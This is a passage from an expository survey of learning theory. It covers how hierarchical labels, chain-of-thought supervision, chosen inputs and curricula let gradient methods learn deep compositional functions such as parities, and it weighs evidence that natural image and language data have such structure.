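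$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\pm\,(h_i^2-1),\qquad y=\tanh(s).$$

$s$ is a degree-4 polynomial in the raw input, with about 4.4 million possible coefficients. A kernel that treats all directions alike needs on the order of $d^4=10^8$ examples to learn anything about $s$. In terms of $h_1,\dots,h_{10}$, $s$ is quadratic and has 55 possible second-degree coefficients.

One can find these ten coordinates by averaging $y\,FF^\top$ over the examples, where the vector $F$ lists the 5,050 quadratic polynomials of the input. Apart from noise, this matrix has only ten large eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors contain the coefficients of the hidden features. These eigenvalues are of order $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, and the noise is of order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, which falls to 0.32 at $n=10^5$. With somewhat more examples, the ten features stand out from the noise. Fitting a quadratic function of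 ten variables and then a curve in one variable takes few further examples. In experiments on a close variant with $d$ between 80 and 140, Dandi and colleagues saw the error drop at about $d^{2.5}$ examples, which is also where the informative eigenvalues separated from the rest.

The parity of eight uniform bits can also be computed hierarchically, but its lower levels provide no such signal, since even the product of two first-level results is uncorrelated with the label.

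### Labels arranged in levels

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves that training can learn much deeper computations if the data come with many more labels. Each example consists of an input and $n$ labels, each $+1$ or $-1$, divided into $r$ levels. A first-level label is the sign of a polynomial of the input with degree at most a constant $K$, and a later-level label is the sign of such a polynomial of lower-level labels. Each polynomial must have absolute value at least 1 on every possible input and a coefficient vector of norm at most $M$.

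The algorithm uses $r$, $K$ and $M$, but no information about which label belongs to which level. A residual network trained by layerwise SGD then predicts all $n$ labels correctly on a fresh input, except with probability $\varepsilon$. The number of examples, the network's size and the running time are polynomial in $n$, $d$, $M$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

A residual network consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Apart from the first, Daniely's blocks compute

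$$z+W_2\,\sigma(W_1z+b),$$

where $W_1$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed, and $W_2$ starts at zero. A block therefore passes its input through unchanged until its turn to train, and training it is a convex problem, namely fitting a linear function of random features. Random features can approximate any low-degree polynomial of their input, so the first block learns the first-level labels. Its outputs have the right signs but are not yet close to $\pm1$, and the polynomials for the second level may fail on such values. Further blocks bring the outputs closer to $\pm1$. Once they are close enough, the next block learns the second-level labels, and the process continues up the hierarchy.

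The parity of 30 bits is an example when the labels are the 30 input bits and the running products $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on, up to the product of all 30. Each running product is the previous one times a single bit, so $K=2$ and there are 30 levels. Gradient descent stayed at chance when it had only the final product, but with all the labels each step is easy to learn. The theorem's explicit bounds are far from practical. For this example and a 1% error, they require over 200,000 blocks and roughly $10^{39}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, although only about $10^9$ different inputs exist.

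The same construction works for any circuit of polynomial size. If every gate has its own label, each label depends on only two others, and layerwise SGD learns the entire circuit, even if it computes a pseudorandom function. According to Daniely, earlier classes that SGD provably learns contain only functions computable by circuits of logarithmic depth, and two layers are enough for nearly all of those classes. The new class includes functions that, as far as anyone knows, need polynomially many layers.

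This result requires every training example to include the value of every label. Daniely notes that a real example usually comes with just one of the labels that apply to it. If all gate values are visible, even a simple program could recover the circuit by testing each of the 16 functions of two bits on every pair of other labels, for each label. The theorem's contribution is to show that a nearly standard network can do this with a gradient method. It does not make a pseudorandom function learnable from its inputs and outputs alone.

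Daniely also considers a teacher who cannot report individual gates, just as someone who recognises a car can point out wheels, windows and dark areas without knowing how their brain detects them. A circuit with $d$ units per layer represents the teacher's brain, and each extra label is a signed majority vote over $k$ randomly chosen units in one layer. If the number of votes per layer is well above $k^2d\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs, the labels form a learnable hierarchy with high probability. For 100-bit inputs, $d=100$ and $k=3$, $k^2d\ln N$ is about 60,000.

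### Writing out the steps

Text often contains worked solutions, which supply intermediate values without anyone labelling a circuit. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) formalised this kind of supervision in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A fixed predictor reads the input and appends one token, then repeats this on the longer sequence. The token appended at step $T$ is the answer. The learner sees either the whole sequence, known as a *chain of thought*, or only the input and the answer.

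*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows that the predictor can be a single threshold neuron. For any circuit of $s$ threshold gates on $n$ inputs, a neuron with $O(ns+s^2)$ weights produces the circuit's output after $O(s^2)$ steps. The input first goes through a fixed encoding that depends only on $n$ and $s$. The earlier construction by Joshi, Vardi and colleagues needed a number of steps exponential in the circuit's depth.

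The neuron applies the same weights at every step. If gate $u$ writes its value at time $t_u$ and gate $v$ reads it at time $t_v$, the neuron multiplies that value by the weight at distance $t_v-t_u$, so two connections at the same distance would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the weights according to a Sidon set, such as 0, 1, 4 and 6, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same difference.

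If the learner sees complete chains of thought, it can learn this neuron in polynomial time. Every step of every sequence is a labelled example for the same halfspace, so linear programming finds weights that agree with all the steps. If the learner sees only the answers, learning the same neuron is infeasible if one-way functions exist. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone also grows linearly with $T$ in the worst case.

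Magen and colleagues trained one ReLU neuron on the internal activations of a convolutional network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. Without access to the network's weights, the neuron learned to match the network's predictions on about 99% of test images.

The theorem assumes that one fixed predictor wrote all the chains. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives hardness results for the same class of threshold predictors when the chains come from different thinkers who write out their steps differently. Having intermediate steps in the data is therefore not always enough for efficient learning.

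### Choosing the inputs

The choice of inputs can expose a target's structure even when each example has only one label. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, consider the parity of an odd number $k$ of unknown bits out of $n$. Half of the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the $k$ relevant bits are either all $+1$ or all $-1$, and the rest are random. Because $k$ is odd, the label there equals the common value of the relevant bits. Each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of $\tfrac12$ with the label overall, and the other bits have none.

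On these inputs, gradient descent trains a two-layer network to small error if $k$ is at most about $n^{1/10}$ and the network is large enough, but still much narrower than $\sqrt n$. After one step, some neurons have nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and almost none elsewhere, and further training combines them into the parity. Methods with fixed features can fit the non-uniform half of the data, but they fail on the uniform half, as they do on parities in general. Their hinge loss on some parity is close to $\tfrac12$ or higher unless the number of features or the size of the coefficients is exponential in $k$. The comparison is only with fixed features, and another algorithm could find the subset from the inputs alone, because two relevant bits agree more often than chance. Daniely and Malach prove their result for exact gradients, and for $k=3$ their error bound falls to around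 0.1 only when $n$ exceeds $10^{22}$, ignoring constants.

The order of the training examples also matters. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) studies a mixture of uniform inputs and sparse inputs, in which most bits take the same value. For a parity of ten bits, if each bit of a sparse input is $-1$ with probability 0.05, the covariance of a relevant bit with the label is 0.074, compared with 0 on uniform inputs. The paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained by noisy gradient descent can learn certain parities if it sees the sparse examples first, while fully connected networks cannot learn them in the same number of steps from the unordered mixture. Earlier proofs used a single step with a very large learning rate, whereas this one covers ordinary learning rates.

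If 1% of the examples are sparse, mixing them with the rest makes the signal roughly 100 times weaker, so detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many examples as in a purely sparse batch. Selecting the sparse examples first reduces this to about 100 times as many.

### Do trained networks find compositional solutions?

Even when a compositional solution exists, gradient descent may find a different one that fits the data equally well. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested this with small networks that map a pixel's coordinates to its colour, so each network draws one picture. Their targets, such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple, came from Picbreeder, where people repeatedly choose their favourite images and an evolutionary algorithm mutates the networks that draw them. The evolved networks consist of reusable parts,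 and a small change to one weight in the skull network usually leaves a recognisable skull. A network trained by gradient descent reproduces the same picture closely, but its internal features are fragmented.

To measure compositional structure, Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight slightly, one at a time, and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the object. The score is the fraction of changes after which it did. When they repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest, one network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and its features became more regular. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on all three pictures, while their method scored above zero on each. When they added or removed up to three layers, the score peaked at one depth, which differed from picture to picture.

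The evidence is limited because the score relies on another model's judgement and each network only has to reproduce a single image. But the networks with fragmented features still fitted their targets, so a network can learn a function without learning its structure. Low error therefore does not prove that training has found the steps that generated the data.

### Does natural data have this structure?

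The theorems about hierarchies help explain practice only if real data contain detectable signals at every level. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network with two hidden layers on a single 3-by-3-pixel patch from each image in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was among the network's five best guesses for 2.6% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. So even nine pixels carry some information about the label, as local correlation requires at the lowest level. The test provides no evidence about higher levels.

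Dandi and colleagues studied the task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. They used the spectrum of each layer's features to predict how many examples it would take for a given feature to emerge from the noise. The features appeared near the predicted sample sizes in more than one layer. With few examples and few training steps, their layer-by-layer spectral method also had a lower test error than networks trained layer by layer with gradient descent. This is direct evidence of a hierarchy with detectable steps, though only for one two-way classification of tiny images.

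For language, the evidence is less direct. Danhofer and colleagues cite an interpretability study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas in its activations before it answered Austin. The study shows that a trained model computes in steps, but not which signals in the training text led it to do so. Daniely suggests that the internet supplies such signals, because people have described the world there at every level, from simple features to complex concepts. Nobody has yet tested whether those descriptions form a hierarchy of the kind the theorem requires.
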